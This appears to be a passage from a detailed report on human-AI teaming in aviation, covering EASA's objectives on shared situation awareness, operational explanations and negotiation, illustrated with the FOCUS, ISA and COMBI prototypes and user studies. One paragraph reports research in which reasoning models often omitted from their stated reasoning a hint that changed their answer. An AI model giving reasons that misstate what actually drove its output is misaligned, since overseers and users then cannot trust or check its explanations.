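Imagine a single pilot and a Level 2B assistant descending towards an airport. The researchers stop the simulation at 6,000 feet and ask ten questions that matter to both. The pilot gets eight right. The system's data are correct on nine. Both are right on seven, including the airspeed, the fuel and the position of the nearest traffic. They differ on the other three:

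| Question | Pilot's answer | System's data | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the selected "33" command? | An angle of 3.3 degrees | 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| What will the altitude be in one minute? | About 5,150 feet | 2,700 feet | 2,700 feet |
| Which runway has the controller assigned? | 27 Right | 27 Left | 27 Right |

The pilot has made the suspected Strasbourg error, which results in the wrong altitude. The system has missed a late change of runway because the controller announced it by radio and the system has no access to speech.

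Between them, the pilot and the system have the right answer to all ten questions. If they notice the three differences and settle each one correctly, the team has all ten right. If the pilot defers to the system, the team has nine right answers but the wrong runway. If the system adopts the pilot's answers instead, the team has eight, and nothing in the cockpit contradicts the pilot's mistaken view of a very steep descent. Safety in this example depends on the team finding the three differences within the next minute or so.

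The amount of overlap is a poor guide to any of this. Suppose a second team's pilot also gets eight questions right and its system nine, but both are right on eight. A test that rewarded overlap would score this team higher, because its members share more right answers and differ on only one question. But there is one question that both get wrong, so the team can never have more than nine right answers, and if both give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

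SAGAT as researchers normally use it would not show whether the first team noticed its differences either. At each stop, an applicant could also ask the pilot which items the assistant has different information about. A pilot who answers "the runway" knows where the risk is, even before anyone has established whether the pilot or the assistant is right.

### Should the AI's picture match the user's?

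In HF-03 and HF-27, EASA appears to want the system's picture of the situation to match the pilot's. But it also wants the system to spot a poor strategy (HF-05) and to detect poor decisions by the user when time is short (HF-07). A system that copied the pilot's picture could do neither, at least when the poor decision came from a wrong picture.

A pilot and an AI system are much more likely to miss the same hazard if some of their misses share a cause. Suppose each misses 1 hazard in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If instead a tenth of each party's misses come from a cause that affects both at once, that cause alone makes them miss together 1 time in 1,000. The remaining misses, 0.009 each, coincide by chance with a probability of 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900.

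More generally, if each party misses a proportion *p* of hazards and a fraction *b* of those misses has a shared cause, the probability that both miss a given hazard is about *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)². Reliability engineers use much the same formula for duplicate pumps and valves.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
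| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If the human and the AI miss all the same things, the second picture of the situation adds nothing. Joint failures double when even 1 miss in 100 has a common cause.

Common causes, which can mislead both the pilot and the AI, are easy to find in a cockpit. A blocked speed sensor can feed the same false number to the display and to the AI. Fog can hide a vehicle on the runway from the pilot and from a camera. Developers may have trained the AI on the judgements of pilots who learned the same rule of thumb as the pilot using it. A common cause can also develop as the team works, if the pilot stops looking at anything the AI hasn't highlighted.

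Even when the human's and the AI's misses are independent, the team must still act on hazards that only one of them registers. If each misses 1 in 100 hazards, then out of 10,000, both will miss about 1, and one will miss about 198 that the other registers. If the team fails to act on a tenth of those 198, it fails on about 20 more hazards, and its overall failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480. Most of the safety gained from a second picture therefore depends on how the team handles disagreement, which needs its own procedure.

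One reading of the objectives removes most of the conflict. EASA includes the state of the end user in its definition of a situation representation, so a system could keep two records, one of the situation as its sensors detect it and another of what the pilot has apparently seen and understood. "Representative of the situation awareness of the end user" would then be a standard for the second record. The first could differ from it, and the system would use the difference to decide what to bring to the pilot's attention. EASA does not say that it intends this reading, and the plainer reading of HF-03 is that the system's picture of the situation should agree with the pilot's.

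The condition that the system must modify its picture on request also needs care. In the ten-question example, the pilot who tells the system "we're landing on 27 Right" is supplying information it could not have obtained itself, so it should accept the statement. If the same pilot says the aircraft is descending at 3.3 degrees, the system already has the autopilot's data, and overwriting them would delete the only correct answer in the cockpit. A sensible design would store the pilot's statement alongside the sensor data and keep the conflict visible.

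### FOCUS, an assistant for startled pilots

HAIKU's assistant for startled pilots, FOCUS (Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations), comes close to this two-record design. It compares where the pilot is looking with where the pilot should be looking.

*FOCUS*, by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, explains how the comparison works. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and software keeps a score for each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude. The score falls while the pilot looks elsewhere, at a rate that depends on the parameter's importance and how fast it is changing. Below one threshold, the software draws a coloured "caution" box around the parameter on the display. If the score keeps falling, the box becomes a red "warning". The box disappears when the pilot glances at it. To identify which instrument the pilot was looking at, the team used a head-mounted tracker and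 visual markers that a camera can locate, as in *Real time head-mounted eye tracking interactions* from ENAC, the French civil aviation university that led the work.

FOCUS is also designed to calm the pilot. Green light around the screens brightens and dims on a ten-second cycle to pace the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat. Sensors measure the pilot's heart activity and skin conductance, among other signals.

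Five professional pilots tried the prototype in an Airbus A320 simulator, each flying alone after about 20 minutes of training. In the first scenario, lightning struck the aircraft on final approach with a bang and a flash, and the automation disconnected. In the second, cargo broke loose just after take-off and the nose pitched up. All five pilots flew the lightning scenario, but only three flew the cargo scenario because the team ran short of time. On a ten-point scale, the pilots rated the lightning strike an average of 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise, against 3.7 and 5 for the cargo shift.

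The pilots rated the awareness support at 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness. One had missed a change in speed and was glad the assistant pointed it out. Another thought he would have checked the right instruments anyway, but said the highlighting saved him time. The calming functions did less well. Nobody noticed the wristband during the exercise, and several pilots said they had no attention to spare for their breathing while dealing with failed automation. Overall, the pilots were unsure whether FOCUS reduced the harm from startle.

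The most instructive result was a fault in the software, which repeatedly failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading and at the indicator that shows whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway. Red boxes stayed around instruments that the pilots had already checked, and as more boxes appeared, some pilots no longer knew where to look first. FOCUS was using an incorrect record of pilots' awareness to direct their attention during an emergency. Under HF-27, an applicant would be expected to find this sort of error in trials.

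Even a perfect eye tracker would cover only perception, the first of Endsley's levels. Duchevet and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighting supports perception, and a pilot can look straight at "33" and misunderstand the command. Their study measured opinions of the assistant. It included no SAGAT questions or comparison flights without the assistant, so it cannot show that anyone's awareness improved. Kirwan writes that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly over two rounds of simulation, but he gives no figures.

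Accounts of FOCUS also differ on whether it can detect startle. Kirwan describes a trained model that does so from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. In the five-pilot study, the experimenters did the detection themselves and switched the support on by hand. A review by members of the same team (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, still lists automatic detection as a future development.

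The most likely explanation is that the model existed but was not yet part of the cockpit prototype. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025), which two of the FOCUS researchers worked on, used recordings of 34 people with no flying experience doing simulated cockpit tasks on a desktop computer. After five minutes, some heard a 100-decibel noise, while others saw the display suddenly switch to reverse video. The best model distinguished between startle, surprise and a calm baseline with 74.9% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best accuracy for distinguishing startle from the baseline alone was 88.8%.

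An overall error rate of 11.2% is respectable for a first attempt with 17 samples of each state, but it is far too high for a cockpit. A detector that checked the pilot every three seconds would make 1,200 checks an hour. If it wrongly reported startle at that same rate, it would raise more than 130 false alarms an hour, while a real startle might occur only once in several years. FOCUS lets the pilot switch the support on or off by hand, but a startled pilot would struggle to remember that.

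### Other recent experiments

Another team, Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues (2026), tested the idea behind FOCUS with a comparison condition in *Improving Pilot Situational Awareness Using a Gaze-Based Assisted Adaptive Interface*. Thirty-four volunteers, mostly undergraduates, flew a simulated aircraft while picking out red and blue symbols on a moving map. Each flew for five minutes with an adaptive map and five minutes with an ordinary one. If a symbol reached the middle of the adaptive map and the eye tracker had not recorded the volunteer looking at it, the software put a white ring around it.

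Half the participants detected more symbols with the adaptive map, 38.9% detected more without it, and the rest did equally well with both. Those percentages fit 36 people better than 34, and in either case chance could easily produce such a split. The benefit was clearer in the second half of the screen, after the rings could appear, where the usual decline in detection was smaller. The software flagged every symbol that a participant had overlooked, but also many they had already seen. Michanetzi and colleagues found no sign that these extra rings distracted anyone, unlike the red boxes in FOCUS, possibly because their participants were on a calm flight and the FOCUS pilots' aircraft had just been struck by lightning.

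Trials of an older assistant, FETA, suggest that looking should not be treated as a substitute for awareness. Causse and colleagues describe the system, which compares a pilot's gaze with the scanning patterns of sixteen experienced airline pilots and issues the alert "check speed" if the pilot neglects the airspeed. In trials with five pilots, it drew their eyes to the instruments. Awareness and heading accuracy tended to improve in the harder scenarios, but in the easier ones the pilots' workload rose slightly and they held their speed slightly less well. Other researchers later reduced unnecessary alerts by also checking whether the neglected parameter was actually going wrong.

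The same review covers two 2025 projects that measured the operator's mental state more directly. AdaptiveCoPilot used light sensors on the head to estimate pilots' workload, and a large language model to adjust its guidance during preflight procedures. With this guidance, eight licensed pilots spent more of their time in a favourable state for perception and working memory than with ordinary or random guidance, and they finished sooner. CODA, a system for air traffic controllers, takes over some of the aircraft when it measures or predicts overload. Causse and colleagues, some of whom worked on CODA, report that it preserved controllers' awareness in simulations, but they give no scores. Neither project's measurements would reveal a disagreement like "27 Left, 27 Right", because a pilot can be mistaken about the runway while calm and alert.

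We may learn more from larger trials. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes simulator flights in which researchers on the EU-funded JARVIS project studied workload and situation awareness with an assistant meant for airliners flown by a single pilot for part or all of a trip. The researchers were still analysing the data. Stanford University (2026) and the US Air Force Test Pilot School had 24 pilots fly a real Learjet through two scenarios, once with an AI assistant and once without. According to FlightGlobal, the measures include how well pilots diagnose ambiguous system failures. Pilots have to understand the instruments to do that, so the trial should test comprehension, which counting glances cannot do.

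## What should an AI explain during an operation, and when?

An investigator can spend months working out why an AI-based system acted as it did before an accident, while a controller with an aircraft on final approach may have ten seconds to understand what the system is doing. An explanation that suits one situation is usually little use in the other. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets separate objectives for each.

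Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 serve engineers, regulators and accident investigators. Engineers want to find bias and unintended behaviour in a model before approval, using tools such as maps of the image areas that most influenced a neural network's output. Investigators need records, and EXP-09 requires them to be complete enough to reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs and to show when its cooperation with the user broke down. This may require also recording the user's voice and actions. An airborne system needs memory that survives a crash.

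EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operational explainability, which means giving the end user understandable, relevant and timely reasons for an output during the operation. EASA wants this from Level 1B upwards because it expects users to lose track of the logic behind decisions as systems make more of them, and explanations are supposed to make up for that. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the technical methods that produce an explanation from operational explainability, which covers what explanations operators need, how much detail to show, when, and for how long.

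### What EXP-10 to EXP-19 ask for

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Does EASA suggest a means of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Establish the need for explanation of each output that matters to the user's tasks | No |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Yes |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Yes |
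| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | Yes |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, if the system allows customisation | Yes |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available | Yes |
| EXP-16 | Let users ask for an explanation or for more detail | Yes |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | No |
| EXP-18 | Train users in what to do when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions | No |
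| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | No |

EXP-12 is the most demanding of the ten because it gives the explanation a testable purpose, which is to let users judge whether a decision is a good one. A pilot can understand an explanation and still be unable to make that judgement. EASA suggests what a relevant explanation might contain: the system's goal, the context in which developers trained it, its reasoning in this case, the features of the situation it considered, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the sources of its data. Data sources already matter between pilots, since two pilots discussing the weather need to know whether they are reading the same radar. But the suggested means of compliance otherwise repeats the objective, and it doesn't describe a trial that would show whether users can judge the decision.

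An explanation containing all of that would be far too long for a busy cockpit, so EXP-13 covers how much detail to give. Urgent situations call for short explanations, and novices may need longer ones. EASA also thinks that users who trust the system may accept less detail. Designing for this is risky because users who trust a system too much are the least likely to look for its mistakes, and they would also have less information to check.

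EXP-18 and EXP-19 rely on monitoring that the engineers' objectives require. One monitor checks whether the inputs are still within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developers have shown that the model works. Another checks whether the model's confidence in its output is high enough. A system needs both because a model's confidence can be high even when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A warning from either monitor is useful only if the user knows what to do next, such as sequencing aircraft by hand until the wind drops, and EXP-18 includes that procedure in training.

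### Explanations that training supplies in advance

EASA uses "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system before an operation and later use to work out its reasons. For example, a pilot who has learned that an assistant always favours the longer runway in heavy rain needs no explanation when it does so. EASA also suggests telling crews beforehand about any customisation by their airline.

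Latent explanations are attractive in an emergency because the user doesn't have to read them, but they have two weaknesses. The user supplies the reason, so it can be wrong, as it was when glass-cockpit crews misunderstood their autopilots. The reason can also go out of date. If developers retrain the model and the airline installs the new version, a pilot may still explain its behaviour with the old version's rules. Documentation for a model change should therefore list which of its users' expectations no longer hold.

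Training can cover an AI's failures as well as its normal behaviour. A safety review during the development of the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), the HAIKU project's runway sequencing prototype, concluded that controllers should see examples of ISA's errors in training so that they would recognise them. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes this review and a series of others, which makes ISA one of the better-documented cases of operational explainability.

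### A sequence change at Alicante

ISA's developers built it for the tower at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. The papers on its design describe three separate parts, although Kirwan describes it in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* as based on a neural network. The first part, a learned model made of many small decision trees, predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. A conventional optimiser then uses those predictions, along with taxi times, wake turbulence and other constraints, to find the order in which the last aircraft finishes with the runway soonest. Finally, hand-written rules generate the explanation.

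In the fast-arrival example, a Ryanair flight is about to land, followed by a KLM departure (KLM321) and then a British Airways arrival (BAW412). When BAW412 comes in too fast, ISA moves it ahead of KLM321, because otherwise BAW412 might have to abandon its landing and KLM321 its take-off. The numbers on the electronic flight strips blink, a magenta box and an arrow mark the change, and a short message gives the reason: "BAW412 approaching too fast".

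| When | What the controller needs to know | What ISA offers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | What the sequence optimises, which data it uses, where its predictions are weak and what happens if nobody responds | An overview of expected traffic; training would have to supply the rest |
| When the order changes | Which aircraft moved, why, and how long there is to object | The blinking strips, the arrow and a one-line reason, but no indication of certainty |
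| While handling the two aircraft | Whether the new order still makes sense | Expected runway times on hovering over a strip; the data and the steps behind the change on clicking |
| After the session | Whether the changes were sound and what the next shift should know | A log of every sequence change |

Venditti and colleagues sorted these explanations into four levels by reading time. They adapted a six-level military scheme, whose longest level takes over an hour to absorb, and reduced it to four after talking to controllers. The traffic overview should take less than 5 seconds to read, the reason for a change less than 10 seconds, and the data behind it less than a minute. The log takes one to five minutes and is meant to be read after the session. This is a sensible way to meet EXP-13 and EXP-16, because the controller gets the short version by default and can ask for more when traffic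 is light.

The wording also matters. For a swap of the first two aircraft, the design paper's example message describes the result: when an aircraft is expected to use the runway and how far ahead of the next one it will be. The message "BAW412 approaching too fast" instead gives a cause, which the controller can check against the aircraft's speed, also highlighted on the radar display in this design. Only the second message contributes much to EXP-12.

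In spring 2025, eight tower controllers tried ISA one at a time in a full-scale simulator, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. Stroeve and colleagues report that the controllers found the explanations clear and the timing mostly appropriate. Some wanted explanations earlier to have more time to react. They also asked for shorter text, or symbols instead of text, and for less delay when ISA recalculated a sequence.

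These are interview results, so they support EXP-11 (clarity) and, to some extent, EXP-15 (timing). They provide little evidence on EXP-12, because the trial has not shown whether controllers can detect a wrong sequence. Stroeve and colleagues list testing with deliberately wrong advice as a next step.

### The explanation has a deadline

ISA has no accept or reject button. A controller accepts its proposal by working in the new order and rejects it by clicking on KLM321 and clearing it for take-off. If the controller does nothing, the strips stop blinking after ten seconds and the new order stays. Kirwan describes this as ISA implementing the change. The action is limited, since no aircraft moves until the controller gives a clearance by radio, but the controller works from the strips. ISA also cannot distinguish a controller who agrees with the new order from one who missed the change while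 looking out of the window.

The traffic sets a harder deadline than the display's ten seconds. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how power grid operators deal with the same problem using a "Last Time To Decide", the moment by which an action must begin to take effect in time. Operators find it by subtracting the time the action takes from the deadline.

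The same subtraction works on a runway. Suppose BAW412 will reach the runway in 150 seconds, and KLM321 needs 110 seconds from clearance to be safely away. A controller who wants to keep the old order has 40 seconds to clear KLM321. If the short reason takes 10 seconds to read, it must appear within 30 seconds, or sooner if the controller needs time to think about it. In the project's step-by-step analysis of this example, ISA was still constructing the explanation 10 seconds after the speed data arrived. The detailed explanation can take up to a minute to read, which is too long to help with this decision.

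Missing this deadline is fairly harmless, because it is then safe to let BAW412 land first. The opposite change is more dangerous. In one scenario from Stroeve and colleagues, ISA moves a departure ahead of an arrival because there is enough time between them. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who then looks back at the strips, sees the departure listed first and clears it late. A minute after ISA displayed its reason for the change, that reason is no longer true, because the arrival is now too close and has to go around.

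An explanation like that needs an expiry time. With "KLM321 first if cleared by 14:32:40", the controller would know how long the advice remains good, and the system could withdraw it afterwards. EASA's guidance on timing doesn't mention expiry. Under that guidance, the system should give information before any action that affects the operation, such as lowering the landing gear, but in a very urgent situation the explanation can wait until afterwards. That exception is reasonable for an action the system takes itself, but less so for advice, because a user who receives the reason afterwards has already had to accept or reject the advice without it.

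### Do explanations improve decisions?

A good explanation should help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The two need separate measurements because someone who accepts all advice never under-relies and, if the AI is right 95% of the time, will also be right 95% of the time without judging any of it.

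Measuring how people respond to wrong AI advice separately from how they respond to correct advice can reveal large differences that an average accuracy score would hide. In a professional dermatology task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice about 85% of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only about 10% of the time.

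Experiments have often found that explanations make people accept more of an AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

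In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. The AI was right 75% of the time.

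With both additions, participants followed right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who had neither. They overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. In 100 decisions, where the advice is right in 75 and wrong in 25, that comes to about 7.2 more correct acceptances (75 × 0.096) and 2.1 more mistaken ones (25 × 0.084).

The additions made things worse overall if accepting wrong advice does more than 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice (7.2 ÷ 2.1). For car prices, the two mistakes probably do about equal harm. In a control tower, rejecting right advice might cause a minute's delay, while accepting wrong advice could put two aircraft on the runway together. A more accurate AI would raise this threshold, to about 22 if it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way. But people who rarely see an error may well check less.

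Participants in the experiment followed the AI's advice more when they could see that the photographs and the specifications pointed to the same conclusion, but seeing a conflict between the two made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that the AI was equally accurate either way, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. In many real systems agreement would be some evidence, and the extra trust would be partly justified. In a cockpit, ignoring the conflict is more worrying than trusting agreement too much, because a conflict between two sensors is often the first sign of trouble.

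Studies of clinicians are more relevant to pilots and controllers than studies of car buyers, who have no professional training in valuing cars. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

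In some cases, clinicians received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. This advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heat maps sometimes highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have exposed the bias, but this evidence was not enough to make the clinicians notice it. With the heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point difference was small enough to be chance.

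Explanations can also make decisions less accurate. In a study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021), *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their accuracy dropped significantly below their unaided level when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation. EXP-11 and EXP-13 call for the same kind of explanation when time is short.

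Professional experience helps people a little in resisting wrong advice from an AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI, some of which were wrong. When they saw only the AI's answer, tutors made errors on 66.0% of the questions the AI got wrong, and the public on 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasons, the groups no longer differed significantly.

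However, explanations do reduce over-reliance in some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five experiments with 731 people, who mostly solved mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze again. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues observe, drawing on other research, that people's ability to verify a claim for themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation.

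This account explains most of the conflicting results. Someone solving a maze can check the AI's answer by following a line with a finger, but a clinician can't easily check a treatment recommendation by reading a sentence in its favour. "BAW412 approaching too fast" is a promising explanation because the controller can check the speed on the radar, although nobody has yet measured whether it helps controllers catch errors.

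### Explanations that do not match the computation

Checking an explanation against the world doesn't show whether it is the system's real reason. BAW412 may be too fast, but ISA may have changed the order for another reason. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the system computed. In EXP-17, EASA writes only that the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" and doesn't define validity, but an explanation that misdescribes the computation can hardly be valid.

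Even in ISA, a relatively easy case, explanations can mislead because the rules that generate them are separate from the optimiser that chooses the order. Suppose BAW412 speeds up just as KLM321's expected taxi time increases by a minute. A rule that detects speed changes would produce the usual message. If the longer taxi time alone would have changed the order, the message would be accurate about BAW412's speed but misleading about why the order changed. A controller who asked BAW412 to slow down would then expect the old order to return, but it would not.

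An applicant can test for this by running the optimiser again with BAW412's original speed and everything else unchanged. If the order goes back to what it was, speed made the difference; otherwise, the explanation has failed. Repeating this on thousands of recorded changes would give a failure rate, which EASA could compare with a limit if it set one.

A ten-second message can't describe an optimiser's whole calculation, so a fair standard for EXP-17 might be that the factors in the message were decisive and that the message includes everything the user needs to predict what happens next.

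An explanation can also faithfully report a prediction that turns out to be wrong. ISA's developers trained its arrival-time model on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, and the model may be less accurate in unusual winds or with military aircraft. If it predicts a landing at 14:32 and the aircraft lands at 14:34, a message giving 14:32 was faithful to the model, although the prediction was two minutes early.

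Neural networks are harder to explain because engineers usually apply a second method to explain them after the fact. Mishra and colleagues note that such methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model, so they cannot all be complete. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same saliency maps. Those maps looked convincing because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

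A virtual co-pilot built on a language model would raise the problem in another form, since it can write a fluent reason for anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may have quite different rates, so an applicant would need to repeat this kind of test on the exact model it wanted approved.

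It is safer to explain only what the designers can trace. ISA's optimiser has a stated goal and a list of constraints that controllers helped to write, so its developers could derive the reason for a change from the calculation. They would still have to treat the learned arrival time as an input with a known error and tell the controller the typical size of that error.

### What a system could show instead

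*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides methods of reducing over-reliance into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Explanations belong to the second group, as do displays of the AI's confidence, which have some of the best support from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated encounters with icing, using an aid that was sometimes wrong about where the ice was forming. The pilots who also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response.

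Such a display works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. Even then, the user needs information that the model lacks. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model that predicted incomes, but did not improve the joint accuracy of person and model. The people in that study had no such information, whereas a controller often gets it from the radio or by looking out of the window. ISA showed no uncertainty estimates in the 2025 trial. Stroeve and colleagues recommend adding an indicator of certainty, and the ISA team accepted that recommendation.

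Displaying a system's limits, as EXP-19 requires, can help people take over faster but can also make them less watchful. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs* (2013), Tove Helldin and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Drivers who could see how well the car was coping took over faster when they had to, but they also spent less time watching the road, presumably because they were relying on the display to alert them. The faster takeovers justify the reduced attention only if the display never misses a problem.

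Showing rejected options gives users something to compare with the recommendation. COMBI, HAIKU's assistant for diverting an airliner, offers up to three airports in less than a minute, and the crew can query each choice. The task takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes unaided, so the pilots have plenty of time to compare the three. However, in experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants did no better when they saw the reasons for the AI's best and second-best answers than when they saw only its confidence. For ISA, the design team has suggested adding alternatives to the after-session log, where users can read them without time pressure.

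Showing raw data, the remaining option, has also had mixed results. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they could weigh the findings themselves. But highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect on over-reliance in *AI Knows Best?*, and showing separate results for the photograph and specifications didn't help anyone spot a bad car price. Based on their own results, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

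A tower display could show nothing extra while the radar and the predicted landing time agree. When they diverge, it might show "BAW412 landing time uncertain by 40 seconds; gap for KLM321 may be too short". The controller could check the speed and would also know that holding the departure was the safe response.

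## How should a human and an AI settle a disagreement?

A controller can understand why ISA has changed the runway sequence and still prefer the old one. With ISA, the controller settles the disagreement by clearing aircraft in whichever order seems better. At Level 2B, EASA expects the user and the system to discuss their differences. Its 2024 concept paper lists "negotiation/argumentation" among the capabilities of a collaborative system, and objectives HF-04 to HF-09 describe what this involves.

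### What EASA means by negotiation

EASA's HF-04 covers decisions that the system makes but that procedures require someone to validate. The system must request a cross-check from the user early enough for the user to intervene. EASA borrows this from the "two man rule", under which a second person confirms certain actions before they happen. The rule catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. EASA does not specify what the system should do if the user does not respond.

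HF-05 covers situations that are complex but normal. A busy user can fixate on one plan and stop considering others. The system should therefore work out where the user's actions are leading and, if it finds a better plan, propose it with reasons. EASA wants the system to compare the plans in operational terms such as time, workload and miles flown. The user may refuse, and the system must then "process and act upon" the refusal. Presumably it should drop the proposal and support the user's plan, but EASA doesn't say whether it may repeat the proposal soon afterwards.

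HF-06 covers abnormal situations, such as a system failure or an unexpected airspace closure. The system should share its diagnosis, the root cause, a remedy and the likely consequences. Much of EASA's guidance here concerns faults that affect the AI itself. For example, a system that issues clearances by voice should detect that its transmitter has failed and that no aircraft can hear it. The remedy may be to switch the AI off, and the user then needs to know which functions will be lost. HF-06 also requires the system to take in the user's arguments, so the user can correct a diagnosis as well as reject it.

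Under HF-07, the system should detect poor decisions when time is short, alert the user and help. Under HF-08, it should propose alternatives and support its positions. EASA describes two ways of doing this. The user and the system can build a solution together, or they can work separately and then compare results. Working separately takes longer but gives a better check, because a pilot who has already seen the system's answer can hardly produce an independent one.

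Under HF-09, either party can propose a new division of tasks. A pilot might hand over the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask the system to run a single check during a radio call.

None of the six objectives states who decides if the human and the AI still disagree at the end. HF-05 implies that the user does, and at Level 2B the user can override any action. This works as long as the user has time to override.

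### A diversion with COMBI

The main appeal of COMBI, HAIKU's diversion assistant, is its speed. A crew needs 12 to 15 minutes to choose an airport unaided. An airliner at 450 knots covers 90 to 113 nautical miles in that time, and may no longer be able to reach an airport that was within range at the start. DLR, the German aerospace research centre, is developing a similar assistant called Hawkeye, which continuously compares airports on up to 15 factors each and displays the best three.

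COMBI's designers based the negotiation on "intentions", which dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, describe as high-level abstractions that the crew and the assistant share. In the prototype that Hentati, Letouze and colleagues tested in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, the pilot ranks three intentions: passenger comfort, airline profitability and the pilots' own mental comfort. The pilot cannot rank safety, which the display shows as a grey bar fixed at 100%, and every route must preserve the legal minimum of fuel.

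In an invented example, the crew of a flight from Marseille to Munich learns that thunderstorms have closed both Munich and the planned alternate. The aircraft burns 40 kg of fuel a minute while holding and must land with at least 1,200 kg left.

| Step | What the crew does | What COMBI does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ranks passenger comfort first | Offers Stuttgart, Zurich and Salzburg, in that order |
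| Query | Asks why Stuttgart comes first | Shows the train connection to Munich, and landing fuel of 2,100 kg against 2,500 kg at Zurich |
| Objection | Reports hearing on the radio that arrivals at Stuttgart are holding for 25 minutes | Adds the delay to its calculation |
| Revision | Waits a few seconds | Removes Stuttgart, where holding would leave only 1,100 kg, and puts Zurich first |
| Decision | Checks Zurich's weather and runway, then chooses it | Loads the new route when the crew asks |

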